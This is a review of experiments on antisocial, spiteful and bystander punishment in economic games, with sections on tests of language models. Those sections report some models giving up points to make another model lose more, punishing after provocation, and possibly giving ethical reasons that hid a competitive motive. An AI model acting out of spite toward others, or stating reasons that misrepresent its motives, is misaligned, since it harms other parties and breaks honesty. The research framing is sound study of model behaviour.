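Free riders can also have a selfish reason to punish each other, and the broad definition counts such punishment as antisocial. The punisher gets back 0.4 tokens for each extra token the target contributes, so a punishment point recovers its one-token cost if the target gives 2.5 more tokens over the remaining rounds. In Andrews's figures, players who had given nothing punished each other about twice as often as they punished full contributors. Revenge on likely punishers and do-gooder derogation would both produce the opposite pattern. The comparison is rough, because many of the encounters between free riders took place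 in cities where students punished more in general.

### An evolutionary explanation

Rand and Nowak ask how a tendency to punish cooperators could survive when it costs the punisher money. In their model, groups drawn at random from a population play a public goods game that members can skip. Cooperators pay to contribute, and defectors take a share without paying. "Loners" stay out for a fixed payoff, which is higher than they would get in a group of defectors but lower than in a group of cooperators. Afterwards everyone, including loners, can pay to punish anyone in the group. Strategies that earn more become more common through reproduction or imitation.

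Without punishment, the population cycles between cooperators, defectors and loners. Defectors exploit cooperators and replace them, loners then do better than defectors who have nobody left to exploit, and cooperators do better than loners once a few cooperators meet. The only punishment earlier models allowed was of defectors by cooperators, which stopped the cycle at cooperation. Rand and Nowak allowed all 24 strategies that pair one of the three actions with a rule for which types of player to punish.

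Suppose a group has two cooperators and three loners, who each earn 1 by staying out. Each cooperator contributes 1, the pot triples to 6, and the cooperators split it for a profit of 2 each. Loners would start to copy them. But if each loner pays 0.3 per cooperator to take 1 from each, the cooperators end up with −1 and the loners with 0.4, so nobody has a reason to copy the cooperators. Once the cooperators are gone, the loners have nobody to punish and pay nothing. Defectors can keep loners out in the same way.

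Rand and Nowak averaged results over 100,000 random sets of payoffs and other parameters. Without punishment, cooperation made up 34 percent of behaviour. It rose to 87 percent when only cooperators could punish and they could punish only defectors, but was 34 percent again when all strategies were available. Strategies that punished cooperators were about as common (40 percent) as those that punished defectors (41 percent).

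Rand and Nowak also ran two small-stakes experiments online. People who skipped an optional public goods game contributed less when they had to play, and they punished high contributors more. This matches the model's prediction, but Rand and Nowak call the evidence preliminary and accept that it has other possible explanations. People who dislike group projects might both avoid them and resent enthusiasts, which would explain the results without the evolutionary model.

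One objection is that the model depends on loners who avoid the game and then give up some of their own payoff to punish the people who played it. García and Traulsen (2012) showed in *Leaving the loners alone* that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish cooperators but loners can't. When Rand and Nowak removed the option to stay out, selection never favoured cooperation over defection. Most laboratory games also lack that option, yet real players often cooperate in them. Rand and Nowak argue that people's preferences evolved in situations where they could opt out.

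The evolutionary explanation for antisocial punishment also depends on anonymity. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, and García and Traulsen modelled players with reputations, and according to the review, selection then worked against all punishment except punishment of free riders. Defectors who don't punish can also free ride on those who punish cooperators, benefiting from the punishment without giving up any of their own payoff. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) argues that this can make punishing defectors effective again.

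García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, again allowed every strategy. Coordinated punishment could emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limited its stability. Including antisocial punishment in a model therefore matters, though whether it destroys cooperation depends on the model's other assumptions. In Rand and Nowak's model, the most successful strategies punish players who act differently and spare those who act as they do. This poorly describes students who gave nothing and punished each other.

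### How well the motives fit

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is aggression driven by competition for status. Aggression fits first-round punishment and players who punish everyone. It also fits their observation that free riders, the likely antisocial punishers, are less willing than cooperators to pay for information about what others contributed, since someone who doesn't care whom they hurt doesn't need that information.

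Status is harder to defend as an explanation for the 16-city results, because anonymous punishers can't gain a reputation for being dangerous. The review also acknowledges that a punisher who gets ahead of the target falls behind everyone who neither punished nor was punished. It suggests that anonymous players may fall back on aggression as a more basic way to establish dominance. That's possible, but none of these experiments tests it.

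Revenge probably matters most in repeated games, and do-gooder derogation when people compete to look good. Neither explains punishment well in one-shot, anonymous games, where spite is a better candidate. The table lists what each motive predicts on its own, with inequity aversion for comparison.

| Motive | Whom the player punishes | When | At what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Whoever they think punished them | Only after receiving punishment, last round included | Even at a poor price, if angry enough |
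| Retaliation in advance | Likely punishers, usually the highest contributors | From the first round; stops before the last if the aim is deterrence | If it prevents larger deductions later |
| Spite | Anyone, whatever they gave | Any round, without provocation | Only if s is greater than 1/k |
| Do-gooder derogation | People who gave more than the punisher, especially the most generous | When someone is comparing them and later rounds remain | Up to the value of looking better |
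| Conformity | Anyone far from the group's usual contribution, high or low | Once a usual contribution is clear | Depends on how much they value the norm |
| Error | Anyone, at random | Mostly early, before players have practice | Largely regardless of price |
| Getting others to pay | People whom they expect to give more afterwards, including fellow free riders | Early; never in the last round | If each token spent brings in at least 2.5 more |
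| Inequity aversion | People who earn more, so never a cooperator | Any round | Only if it reduces inequality enough to justify the cost |

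## How can an experiment separate spite, revenge and deterrence?

Suppose Dora, who gives nothing, pays in round 5 of 10 to take 6 tokens from Anna, who gives 20. Dora may want revenge because she suspects that Anna punished her in round 4. She may hope to deter Anna from punishing her in round 6. Or she may act out of spite, just because she likes seeing Anna lose money. In a fixed group, all three motives can lead to the same deduction, and Dora may have more than one. To tell them apart, experimenters have to change the game so that at least one of them can't apply.

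### What each change rules out

The easiest remedy is to look only at the first round. This rules out revenge, but Dora could still benefit from discouraging Anna over the next nine rounds, and more of the deductions may be mistakes. In the last round, Dora can no longer benefit from deterrence, but she has had nine rounds to build up grudges. Looking at both rounds doesn't solve this, because a player who punishes cooperators in both could be deterring them in the first and taking revenge in the last.

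Experimenters can also put players in new groups every round, as Fehr and Gächter did with their Strangers. Dora then can't get back at the person who punished her, though she can still take her anger out on someone else. She has little reason to deter her target for her own benefit, but she could still do it to protect the target's next partners.

Hiding who punished doesn't rule out revenge or deterrence as a motive. Free riders who wanted revenge in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment could usually guess who had punished them. Anonymous punishment can also deter, because a free rider can learn that keeping tokens leads to punishment without knowing who imposed it.

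A one-shot game rules out both revenge for earlier deductions and deterrence in later rounds. Gächter and Herrmann ran one-shot games in four Russian and Swiss cities, and many participants still punished others, including some above-average contributors.

Punishment in a one-shot game could come from spite, but also from anger at people who are expected to punish, or from do-gooder derogation. Some participants may punish out of habit, because they usually do meet people again outside the laboratory. Participants also get no practice, so mistakes are as much of a problem as in the first round of a longer game.

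### A price at which nobody gets ahead

One-shot play also does not show whether a free rider wants to hurt the cooperator or just to finish further ahead. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) examined this in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* by changing the price of punishment.

In their main experiment, 213 students in Zurich played a prisoner's dilemma once, in anonymous groups of three. This works like a public goods game with only two choices, to cooperate or to defect. Each cooperator added 12 tokens to each other player's earnings, but any player could earn 8 tokens more by defecting. If all three cooperated, they earned 36 tokens each, and if all three defected, they earned 20 each. In mixed groups, each defector earned 20 tokens more than each cooperator.

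Before learning what the others had done, the students decided how much they would spend on punishing them in each possible case. For 120 of the students, each token spent removed 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. For the other 93, each token spent removed one, so punishment could not change the gap in tokens between punisher and target.

| Share who punished | One token removes 2.5 or 3⅓ | One token removes one |
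|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |
| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |

When punishment was cheap, defectors punished each other about as often as they punished cooperators, which suggests that they did not resent cooperators in particular. When each token spent on punishment removed one token from the target, only one of 46 defectors punished anyone. Falk and colleagues conclude that defectors punish to increase the difference between their own earnings and the target's.

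However, a mildly spiteful player would behave in the same way. Suppose a player who wants to win cares about their own earnings plus t times their lead over the target, where t is positive. Spending one token to remove k tokens changes this player's utility by −1 + t × (k − 1), so they punish only if k is greater than 1 + 1/t. A spiteful player who puts weight s on the other person's loss punishes if k is greater than 1/s. The two thresholds are identical when s = t/(1 + t), which is always below 1, so we can't tell from these choices whether the defectors wanted to win or to hurt someone. The choices at the one-to-one price are evidence against very strong spite, since players with an s above 1 would have kept punishing.

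Most cooperators still punished defectors when each token they took cost them a token. Those who punished took an average of 8.0 tokens, compared with 8.3 when punishment was cheaper, so they spent about 2.5 times as much to do nearly the same damage. Inequity aversion can't explain this, because one-to-one punishment leaves the payoff gap between punisher and defector unchanged. Spite is also a poor explanation, because cooperators almost never punished each other. The remaining explanation is that they wanted to harm people for defecting, which Falk and colleagues call retaliation. This could be revenge or norm enforcement, since everyone who punished a defector was also a victim.

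The results for defectors are less certain. Falk and colleagues repeated the cheap version with 102 other students, who responded to what their group members had actually done. Only four of the 23 defectors (17.4 percent) punished cooperators.

Antisocial punishment also doesn't always disappear when punishers lose as much as their targets. Sylwester and colleagues report that in Egas and Riedl's experiment, it made up 28 percent of punishment acts when each token spent removed three from the target, and 22.3 and 18.5 percent in two versions with equal losses. Those participants played several rounds, so some may have been angry about earlier deductions.

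### Punishment that the target never hears about

Even in a one-shot game, a player may punish to deter the target from behaving the same way outside the laboratory. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, ruled out this motive by never telling some targets about the punishment.

In this experiment, 111 men in Zurich played the punisher in a series of trust games. The punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied this money by a factor of two to six, and the trustee could return 0, 25 or 50 percent of it. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to take twice that amount from the trustee. Each man played 54 games, always with different people, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen game.

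In "open" games, the trustee later learned from a message whether the punisher had punished him. In "hidden" games he got no message, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much money he had initially received. The punishers knew this and had to pass a quiz on it. In a third type of game, a computer decided how much the trustee returned, so the trustee was just as rich but had done nothing wrong.

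Someone who cares only about deterrence has no reason to pay for hidden punishment. Yet punishers paid for it, and spent more when the trustee had returned nothing than when he had been fair. They also spent more when the trustee himself had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had made that choice for him, so inequity aversion can't be the only reason. This is good evidence that people will pay to make wrongdoers suffer even if nobody learns from it. Crockett and colleagues call this retribution, which is broader than revenge, because punishers also paid for hidden punishment, though less, when the trustee had cheated only the bystander.

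Deterrence probably mattered too. Punishers spent more on open punishment than on hidden punishment, especially when the trustee had returned nothing. But Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that some punishers may have wanted the trustee to know about the punishment simply because knowing would hurt. This difference in spending may therefore overstate how much deterrence mattered.

Punishers occasionally took money from a trustee who had returned half, the most he could. This is close to antisocial punishment, and the amount they took did not differ between open and hidden games. Crockett and colleagues suggest that these punishers wanted to harm fair players and weren't trying to discourage fairness. But there were only a few such cases, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers recommend repeating the test in populations where antisocial punishment is more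 common.

Asking people about their motives would not have worked. On a five-point scale, the men rated deterrence at 3.06 and retribution at 1.75. Men who said they cared about deterrence spent more on open than on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42), but what the men said about retribution had almost no relationship with how much they spent on it (0.02).

### Harm without provocation

Hidden punishment still comes after the target has done something that the punisher may resent. Abbink and colleagues designed games in which players can destroy the money of a stranger who has done nothing to them. Sylwester and colleagues cite two of these studies, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) and Abbink and Herrmann (2011), in connection with a human tendency towards spite.

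An experiment can give two strangers 10 tokens each and let one of them pay 1 token to destroy 3 of the other's. That player has nothing to avenge and no generous act to resent, and an inequity-averse player would leave equal amounts alone. If the two never meet again, deterrence is no reason to pay either. Someone who pays anyway may be spiteful or want to be ahead, but may also be confused or bored.

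Small changes to the game can bring other motives back. If both players can destroy money at the same time, one may do so because he expects the other to. If one starts with more, the other may destroy money only to catch up.

### The same test for language models

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave a similar choice to eight language models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen 3 model. Each model picked one of four options that gave points to itself and to another model. The researchers used three menus, shown here with the chooser's points first.

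| Option | Constant gap | Increasing gap | Decreasing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 5, 9 |
| B | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| C | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| D | −3, −5 | −1, −6 | −3, −4 |

Option A always gives the chooser its highest available score but leaves it behind the other model, even in the "constant gap" menu. Choosing B instead lowers the chooser's score by one point and the other model's by five to eight. A chooser could pick B out of mild spite, but also to get ahead or because it dislikes being behind.

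Option C in the constant-gap menu is a better test. Choosing C instead of B lowers both models' scores by three points, so the gap stays at two. Falk and colleagues used the same one-to-one ratio. If a model understands the menu and bases its choice only on the two scores, it will prefer C to B only if it puts more weight on the other's loss than on an equal gain of its own.

From this menu, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time. Ramamoorthy and colleagues suspect that the ethical reasons these models gave concealed a competitive motive. They write that Mistral Small also reliably chose B, but they describe it as cooperative. Since the models made the same choice, this distinction has to rest on their explanations. The study's "self-first" score is also misleading because it measures sacrifice. It is zero for the option that gives the model the most points and rises as the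 model gives up more.

Only the first of three turns in each conversation was unprovoked. In the second turn, the researchers told the model whether it was ahead or behind, and in the third they told it what the other model had supposedly chosen. A Qwen model switched from A to C after being told that its opponent had made an aggressive choice, and gave up four points by doing so. It could have had the same two-point lead by choosing B and giving up only one. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite, but revenge fits at least as well. Llama 4 Maverick, the most destructive model, also started with moderate choices and became harsher over the conversation. Unprovoked and provoked choices are hard to separate because the researchers averaged scores over turns.

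Some choices may have been mistakes. A DeepSeek model justified option D in the decreasing-gap menu by writing that −3 points for itself and −4 for the other left the other ahead by one point, when the model itself would have been ahead.

The prompt may also have encouraged rivalry, because it described the game as part of a 100-point evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasons for choosing B included that a modest advantage was reasonable in a competitive evaluation. Such a choice may reflect the model's interpretation of the task rather than a general preference for others to lose.

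The study shows that some models will give up points when doing so makes another model lose more. It doesn't show that they would do so outside a contest, or when the stakes are anything other than points in a prompt. A cleaner version would start both models with equal scores, avoid wording about evaluation and record only the first choice in each conversation. It should also check that the model can say who would be ahead under each option.

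### Four treatments

A small experiment can combine most of these remedies. Two people have each given 20 tokens in a group where everyone did the same, so each of them now has 32. One of them, the player, can pay 1 token to take 3 from the other, the target. For the same price, the player can give the target 3 tokens instead. The four treatments differ in what has happened before and what happens next:

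- No loss. Nothing else has happened. The target will never learn what the player does, and the two will not meet again.
- Accidental loss. A computer has taken 6 tokens from the player and 2 from the target, which leaves them with 26 and 30. The player's decision again stays hidden.
- Deliberate loss. The target has paid 2 tokens to take 6 from the player, so they again have 26 and 30. The player's decision still stays hidden.
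- Deliberate loss with a future. The target has done the same, but will learn what the player does. The two then play another round in which the target can deduct again.

This is when a player with only one motive would deduct tokens:

| Motive | No loss | Accidental loss | Deliberate loss | Deliberate loss with a future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite, or wanting to be ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
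| Dislike of being behind | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenge | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deterrence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Error | As often as giving | As often as giving | As often as giving | As often as giving |

Real players will have mixed motives, so the differences between treatments matter more than any single rate. Suppose 5 percent of players deduct tokens after no loss, 8 percent after an accidental loss, 30 percent after a deliberate loss, and 45 percent after a deliberate loss when they will interact with the target again. The increase from 8 to 30 percent would be the best estimate of revenge. The increase from 30 to 45 percent would reflect both deterrence and the wish to let the target know about the deduction. It could also understate deterrence, because some players will hold back for fear that the target will deduct again.

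With language models, each treatment needs a new conversation. Otherwise, a model that lost 6 tokens in one treatment might take revenge in the next, and the experimenter would count it as spite.

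## Do bystanders punish the same offence as victims do?

Another way to distinguish revenge from norm enforcement is to give victims and bystanders the same chance to punish, since bystanders have no loss to avenge. If the offence, the price of punishment and the damage it does to the offender are the same for both groups, the difference in their spending shows how much punishment depends on having been harmed. Bystanders' spending needs an explanation other than revenge, and many economists interpret it as norm enforcement.

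### Dictators and their observers

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, ran four experiments with students in Zurich. The first was a dictator game with 66 students. The dictator had 100 points and could give up to 50 to a recipient, who had none. A bystander with 50 points could then take 3 points from the dictator for each point spent. The students played once and anonymously. Bystanders had to say in advance how many points they would deduct for each possible transfer (the strategy method).

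At every transfer below 50, roughly 60 percent of the 22 bystanders punished the dictator. They spent an average of 14 points punishing a dictator who gave nothing, which lowered his payoff by 42. He still finished 8 points ahead of a dictator who shared equally. Dictators who gave half received almost no punishment.

Another experiment, with 92 students, compared victims and bystanders directly. Each recipient could punish their own dictator in one condition and a dictator from another group in the other. No two recipients could punish each other's dictators, so they couldn't trade favours. Fehr and Fischbacher based their main comparison on the condition each student played first, because the order affected how much students punished.

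| For each 10 points the dictator kept back | Victims | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points spent on punishment | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Resulting loss to the dictator | 13.6 | 6.2 |

Keeping 10 more points therefore lowered a dictator's earnings when the victim could punish, but raised them when a bystander could. About a fifth of the victims and a quarter of the bystanders also deducted points, usually only a few, from some dictators who gave more than half.

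### Defectors and their observers

The other two experiments used a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players could keep 10 points or send them to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points sent. In the larger experiment, with 94 students, players could punish either their own partner or someone from another pair. The table shows the share of players who punished and the average number of points spent on punishment, including players who spent nothing.

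| Target | Punished by own partner | Punished by a bystander, if the target's partner cooperated | Punished by a bystander, if the target's partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 66.7%, 8.4 points | 58.7%, 3.1 points | 32.6%, 1.4 points |
| Cooperator | 8.3%, 0.7 points | 15.2%, 0.6 points | 15.2%, 0.7 points |

Victims and bystanders mostly chose the same targets, but victims spent much more on punishing them. The first column slightly understates how harshly victims punished, because it includes a few players who had also defected and so weren't really victims. Among players who had cooperated, 69 percent punished a partner who defected, and 68 percent punished a stranger who had defected on a cooperator. The victims spent 9.2 points on average and the bystanders 3.7.

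A defector gained 10 points by defecting. Victims took away about 25 on average, while a bystander took away about 9, so a defector punished only by a bystander still gained slightly. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be because each offender faced only one bystander. A second bystander who spent as much on punishment would have made defection unprofitable. But two bystanders can also each leave the punishing to the other. In an experiment in Britain and India, Kamei, Sharma and Walker let bystanders punish one another as well. In Britain, bystanders strongly punished other bystanders who failed to punish defectors, which encouraged them to do so. In India, there was less punishment overall, and bystanders did not discipline one another in this way.

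### Harm or inequality?

The offence also makes victims poorer, but not bystanders. In the dictator game, each point the dictator keeps widens the gap between him and his own recipient by two points, because he has one more and the recipient has one less. It widens the gap between him and a bystander by only one. Inequity-averse players would therefore punish their own dictator more than someone else's, even if they didn't care who had been wronged. In Fehr and Fischbacher's data, victims' punishment rose 2.2 times as fast as bystanders' as the dictator kept more, close to the predicted factor of two.

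In *An exploration of third and second party punishment in ten simple games*, Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2012) put the same people in the positions of victim and bystander. A simple model in which everyone is either selfish or inequity-averse best explained how people punished in both roles. Many bystanders did not punish impartially, even though they had nothing at stake.

Inequality doesn't explain everything, however. In Fehr and Fischbacher's smaller prisoner's dilemma experiment, 24 bystanders with 40 points each could punish either player in a pair:

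| Target | Target's points | Bystanders who punished |
|---|---|---|
| Defector whose partner cooperated | 55 | 45.8% |
| Cooperator whose partner cooperated | 45 | 4.2% |
| Defector whose partner defected | 25 | 20.8% |
| Cooperator whose partner defected | 15 | 8.3% |

Of the 24 bystanders, five punished mutual defectors, who were already 15 points behind them, and only one punished mutual cooperators, who had 45 points each. We wouldn't expect this from people who dislike being behind, who might take points from the cooperators but would leave the defectors alone. These numbers are small, but in the larger experiment, too, more bystanders punished a defector whose partner had also defected (15 of 46) than a cooperator whose partner had also cooperated (7 of 46).

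The dictator experiment also provides other evidence against the inequality explanation. Bystanders had received different amounts from their own dictators, so some were much further behind the target than others, but this made no significant difference to how much they punished.

Bystanders spent only about 0.6 points punishing each player when both had defected, compared with 3.4 on a defector who had exploited a cooperator. The exploiter had behaved worse, but was also 15 points ahead of the bystander. Disapproval can explain why bystanders punished both kinds of defector, and inequality could explain much of the difference in how much they spent.

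### Witnesses who felt envy

In *Do humans really punish altruistically*, Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) argued that features of these games inflate punishment by bystanders. Bystanders can only punish or do nothing. The strategy method also makes them choose a punishment for each of a series of increasingly stingy transfers, and a student who wants to be helpful can easily guess why. They added that the recipient sees the result, so a bystander has an audience, and that the evidence for bystanders' anger came from asking people about imaginary situations.

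They designed their own experiment to remove all these problems. In the first round, 315 students at the University of Miami either had $5 at stake or watched someone else who did. A "dictator", in fact a computer script, took $4 or nothing from that person. In the second round, everyone had a new $5. Each student could give money to the former dictator, do nothing, or take money from him at a cost of 25 cents per dollar. The students believed that no third player could see what they did.

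| After the dictator took $4 | Victims (61) | Witnesses (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Took any money from him | 34% | 17% |
| Took at least $4 | 21% | 3% |
| Average anger, from 0 to 5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Witnesses were no angrier than students who had watched a fair dictator, but they were more envious. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that victims punished and witnesses did not, which is a little too strong, since 11 of the 65 witnesses paid to take money from the dictator. The statistical test shows only that the typical witness's punishment was not distinguishable from zero. Still, few witnesses deducted $4, and any smaller deduction left the dictator with a profit. This counts against the view that a lone bystander will keep people honest.

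The evidence that envy drove these few witnesses to punish is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues gave another 45 witnesses $9 in the first round, as much as the unfair dictator ended up with. These witnesses felt less envy but did not punish significantly less. They should have punished less if envy had been the main motive, but so few witnesses punished in the first place that a drop would have been hard to detect.

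Pedersen and colleagues also described the game to other people and asked what they would do. In an online sample, 16 percent of those who imagined being witnesses said they would take at least $4, compared with 3 percent of actual witnesses. In a student sample, 6 percent said they would, which is not obviously different from the actual rate. Both samples greatly overestimated how angry they would be as witnesses. So people are bad at predicting their anger at a stranger's mistreatment, but it's less clear that this mistake causes much of the punishment in experiments like Fehr and Fischbacher's.

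### Does bystander punishment survive better designs?

The main reply came from Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*. They varied how much money bystanders had and whether bystanders decided in advance (the strategy method) or after seeing what the dictator did. Poorer bystanders reported more envy, but neither change significantly affected punishment. Bystanders who punished more tended to be angrier, not more envious. This is good evidence against two of the suspected artefacts, envy and the strategy method, but it doesn't rule out that participants punish because they have nothing else to do.

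*Third Party Reward and Punishment* (Almenberg, Dreber and colleagues, 2010) let bystanders reward dictators as well as punish them. According to Pedersen and colleagues, bystanders still punished dictators who gave nothing, by a small amount on average. But participants knew that they might not have a partner, in which case their decision would cost them nothing. Pedersen and colleagues therefore call these decisions somewhat hypothetical.

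In the five experiments of *The unresponsive avenger* (Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough, 2018), a stranger insulted someone instead of taking their money. Participants who were insulted became angry and punished the insulter. Those who saw a friend insulted did the same to a lesser degree. Those who saw someone they didn't know insulted felt some anger but generally did not punish. Only one of the five experiments found any punishment on behalf of a stranger, and the researchers suspect that those participants feared the experimenter's disapproval.

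This is partly a concession, because the 2013 experiment found no extra anger among witnesses. The disagreement has narrowed to whether bystanders are angry enough to pay to punish. In the games with money, some clearly are. Fewer pay when they have alternatives and privacy, but no experiment described here changes these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each matters.

### Railway stations and daily life

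Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2014), in *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field*, had actors drop litter in front of strangers at a railway station. The strangers didn't know they were in an experiment, so they weren't trying to please the experimenter. Some confronted the litterer, and some withheld help when the litterer needed it shortly afterwards. They were less likely to confront the litterer when they could also refuse to help. Other strangers did not reward people who confronted litterers, so hope of reward is a less likely motive.

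This result is harder to dismiss than one from a laboratory, because confronting a stranger can be unpleasant and even dangerous. But litter spoils the station for everyone who uses it, so it harms passers-by slightly too. The study therefore shows that people sometimes punish strangers over a tiny harm, but not that they do so when they haven't been harmed at all.

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) compared victims with bystanders in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*. They followed 257 people, who reported 1,507 violations they had experienced or seen. People were more likely to confront offenders who had wronged them personally. They were more likely to gossip when the offence was serious, when they had little power, or when they cared less about the offender. These self-reports are less exact than deductions in a game because the offences differ between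 reports, but they suggest that a bystander who pays nothing to punish an offender in a laboratory might still have told a friend about them.

### Is it evidence of norm enforcement?

Bystander punishment is good evidence that people share a norm, but weaker evidence that they will pay to enforce it. Bystanders punished defectors who had less money than they did and spared cooperators who had more, a pattern that neither revenge nor envy explains well. The amount they spend is less informative because it depends on whether they can do anything else with their money and who might be watching. The same caution applies to the large shares of bystanders who punished in Henrich and colleagues' 15 populations, because that game also let them choose only between punishing and doing nothing.

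A bystander may also have a personal reason to punish, because someone who cheats a stranger today may cheat the bystander tomorrow. In an anonymous, one-shot game, that reason could matter only as a habit. Krasnow (2016) questions the popular hypothesis that bystander punishment evolved to keep wrongdoers useful to the group, because the hypothesis relies on assumptions about human evolution that may be wrong. Even if the tendency evolved because punishing benefited bystanders' ancestors personally, bystanders today may simply want to see rule-breakers punished.

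### Language models as victims and bystanders

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested language models as both victims and bystanders. They used four pairs, each with an ordinary model and one that reasons at length before answering: GPT-4o and o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking.

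In the victim's version, the model and a partner each had 100 points and could give the other 50, which the experimenters doubled. According to the prompt, the model had given its 50 points and the partner had given nothing. In the bystander's version, participant B took points from participant C, so C lost 50 and B gained 30. In both versions, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender, or do nothing. Li and Shirado ran each prompt 100 times per model.

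| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79% | 100% |

In all four pairs, the reasoning model punished less often as a victim than its ordinary counterpart did. As bystanders, o1 and Gemini's Thinking version also punished less, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished more. Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing from prosocial effort in general, since it also gave less in the cooperation games. This description fits o1 well but not R1, which never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game yet punished every time as a bystander.

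None of the six models in the table punished more often as a victim than as a bystander, and GPT-4o punished more than seven times as often when someone else had suffered the loss. This appears to reverse the human pattern, but the two versions differed in more than who suffered the loss. The partner in the victim's version failed to give a present, while participant B took something that belonged to C. Many people would also think that taking is worse. A deduction of 30 points cancels B's gain, whereas the partner in the victim's version gained 100 and would keep most of it. The partner could also deduct points, which B could not, so a model might have held back to avoid a conflict.

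The price and the damage match, but the act does not, so the results can't show how much these models' punishment depends on having been harmed. The bystander's version also has the weakness that Pedersen and colleagues found in the human games, because punishing is the only action available to the model. A rate of 98 or 100 percent shows that a model answers one wording consistently, but it is little evidence of what the model would do if it could also compensate C. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December of that year, so these figures also describe fairly old models.

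A fairer test needs four prompts, in which the offender either withholds a gift or takes points, and the victim is either the model or C. The amounts stay the same, and only the model can deduct points. If GPT-4o rarely punished withholding and nearly always punished taking, whoever the victim was, the difference between its 13 and 98 percent punishment rates would be due to the offence, not to whether the model was a victim or a bystander.

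## Do people punish because others are watching?

People who see a bystander punish a cheat may trust the bystander more afterwards, so $2 spent on punishment could bring in $5 later. When punishment is public, we therefore can't tell whether the bystander would have paid to enforce the norm in private. Pedersen and colleagues suspected that having an audience inflated punishment in earlier bystander experiments. Testing this requires comparing the same decision with and without an audience. The experimenter counts as an audience too, since participants usually know that someone will read their answers.

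### Envelopes and announcements

In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) kept even the experimenter from knowing who had punished. Students at the University of Pennsylvania played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player saw the first player's choice before moving. In one game, the first player cooperated and the second defected. Mutual cooperation would have paid each player $25, but the defector got $30 and the cooperator got nothing.

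Another 87 students each saw this outcome and received $10. They could keep the money or spend it on deductions, and every dollar spent took $3 from the defector. In the anonymous condition, they sealed the money for deductions in an envelope and dropped it into a closed bin on their way out. In another condition, they counted it in front of an experimenter. In the most public condition, they knew they would have to stand up and announce the amount to everyone in the session.

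| Who would know | Share who punished | Average spent, out of $10 | Average loss to the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 | $3.18 |
| The experimenter | 65% | $2.54 | $7.62 |
| The experimenters and the other students | 67% | $3.17 | $9.51 |

The defector had gained $5 by defecting, and people punished heavily enough to make that unprofitable only when someone else would know about the punishment. Most of the increase came with a single observer, and the further rise with a roomful of students was not significant.

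An earlier trust game experiment by Kurzban and colleagues had a weaker result. Of the students who could punish an untrustworthy player, 38 percent did so anonymously and 47 percent did so when the experimenter would know. The main test fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The difference was clear only in the share of students who spent more than half of their money.

The students may only have been trying to please the experimenter. Kurzban and colleagues reply that wanting to look suitably punitive is a concern for reputation, which they set out to test. That seems fair, but the effect could then depend on what participants think the audience wants. Students who expected the experimenter to disapprove of deductions might have spent less on them when observed. None of the students wrote that they had punished because of the audience, though at least one lied to the room about the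 outcome.

### Why punishing could make someone look trustworthy

*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation for why people might think well of someone who punishes a stranger by taking their money. A costly signal is an act that observers can treat as evidence of a quality because people who have that quality give up less by doing it. In their model, "Signallers" can pay to punish selfish people, and "Choosers" then decide whether to accept the Signallers as partners.

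Some Signallers are trustworthy, which here means they do better by cooperating with someone who trusts them. Others do better by exploiting a partner. Choosers want trustworthy partners but can't see who they are.

Some Signallers lose less by punishing than they gain from being chosen, while others lose more. The model's main assumption is that trustworthy people are more often in the first group. For example, people who depend on long-term relationships have reason both to be trustworthy and to protect others from harm, because those they protect may repay them. Trustworthy people also tend to have more partners, who can shield them from retaliation.

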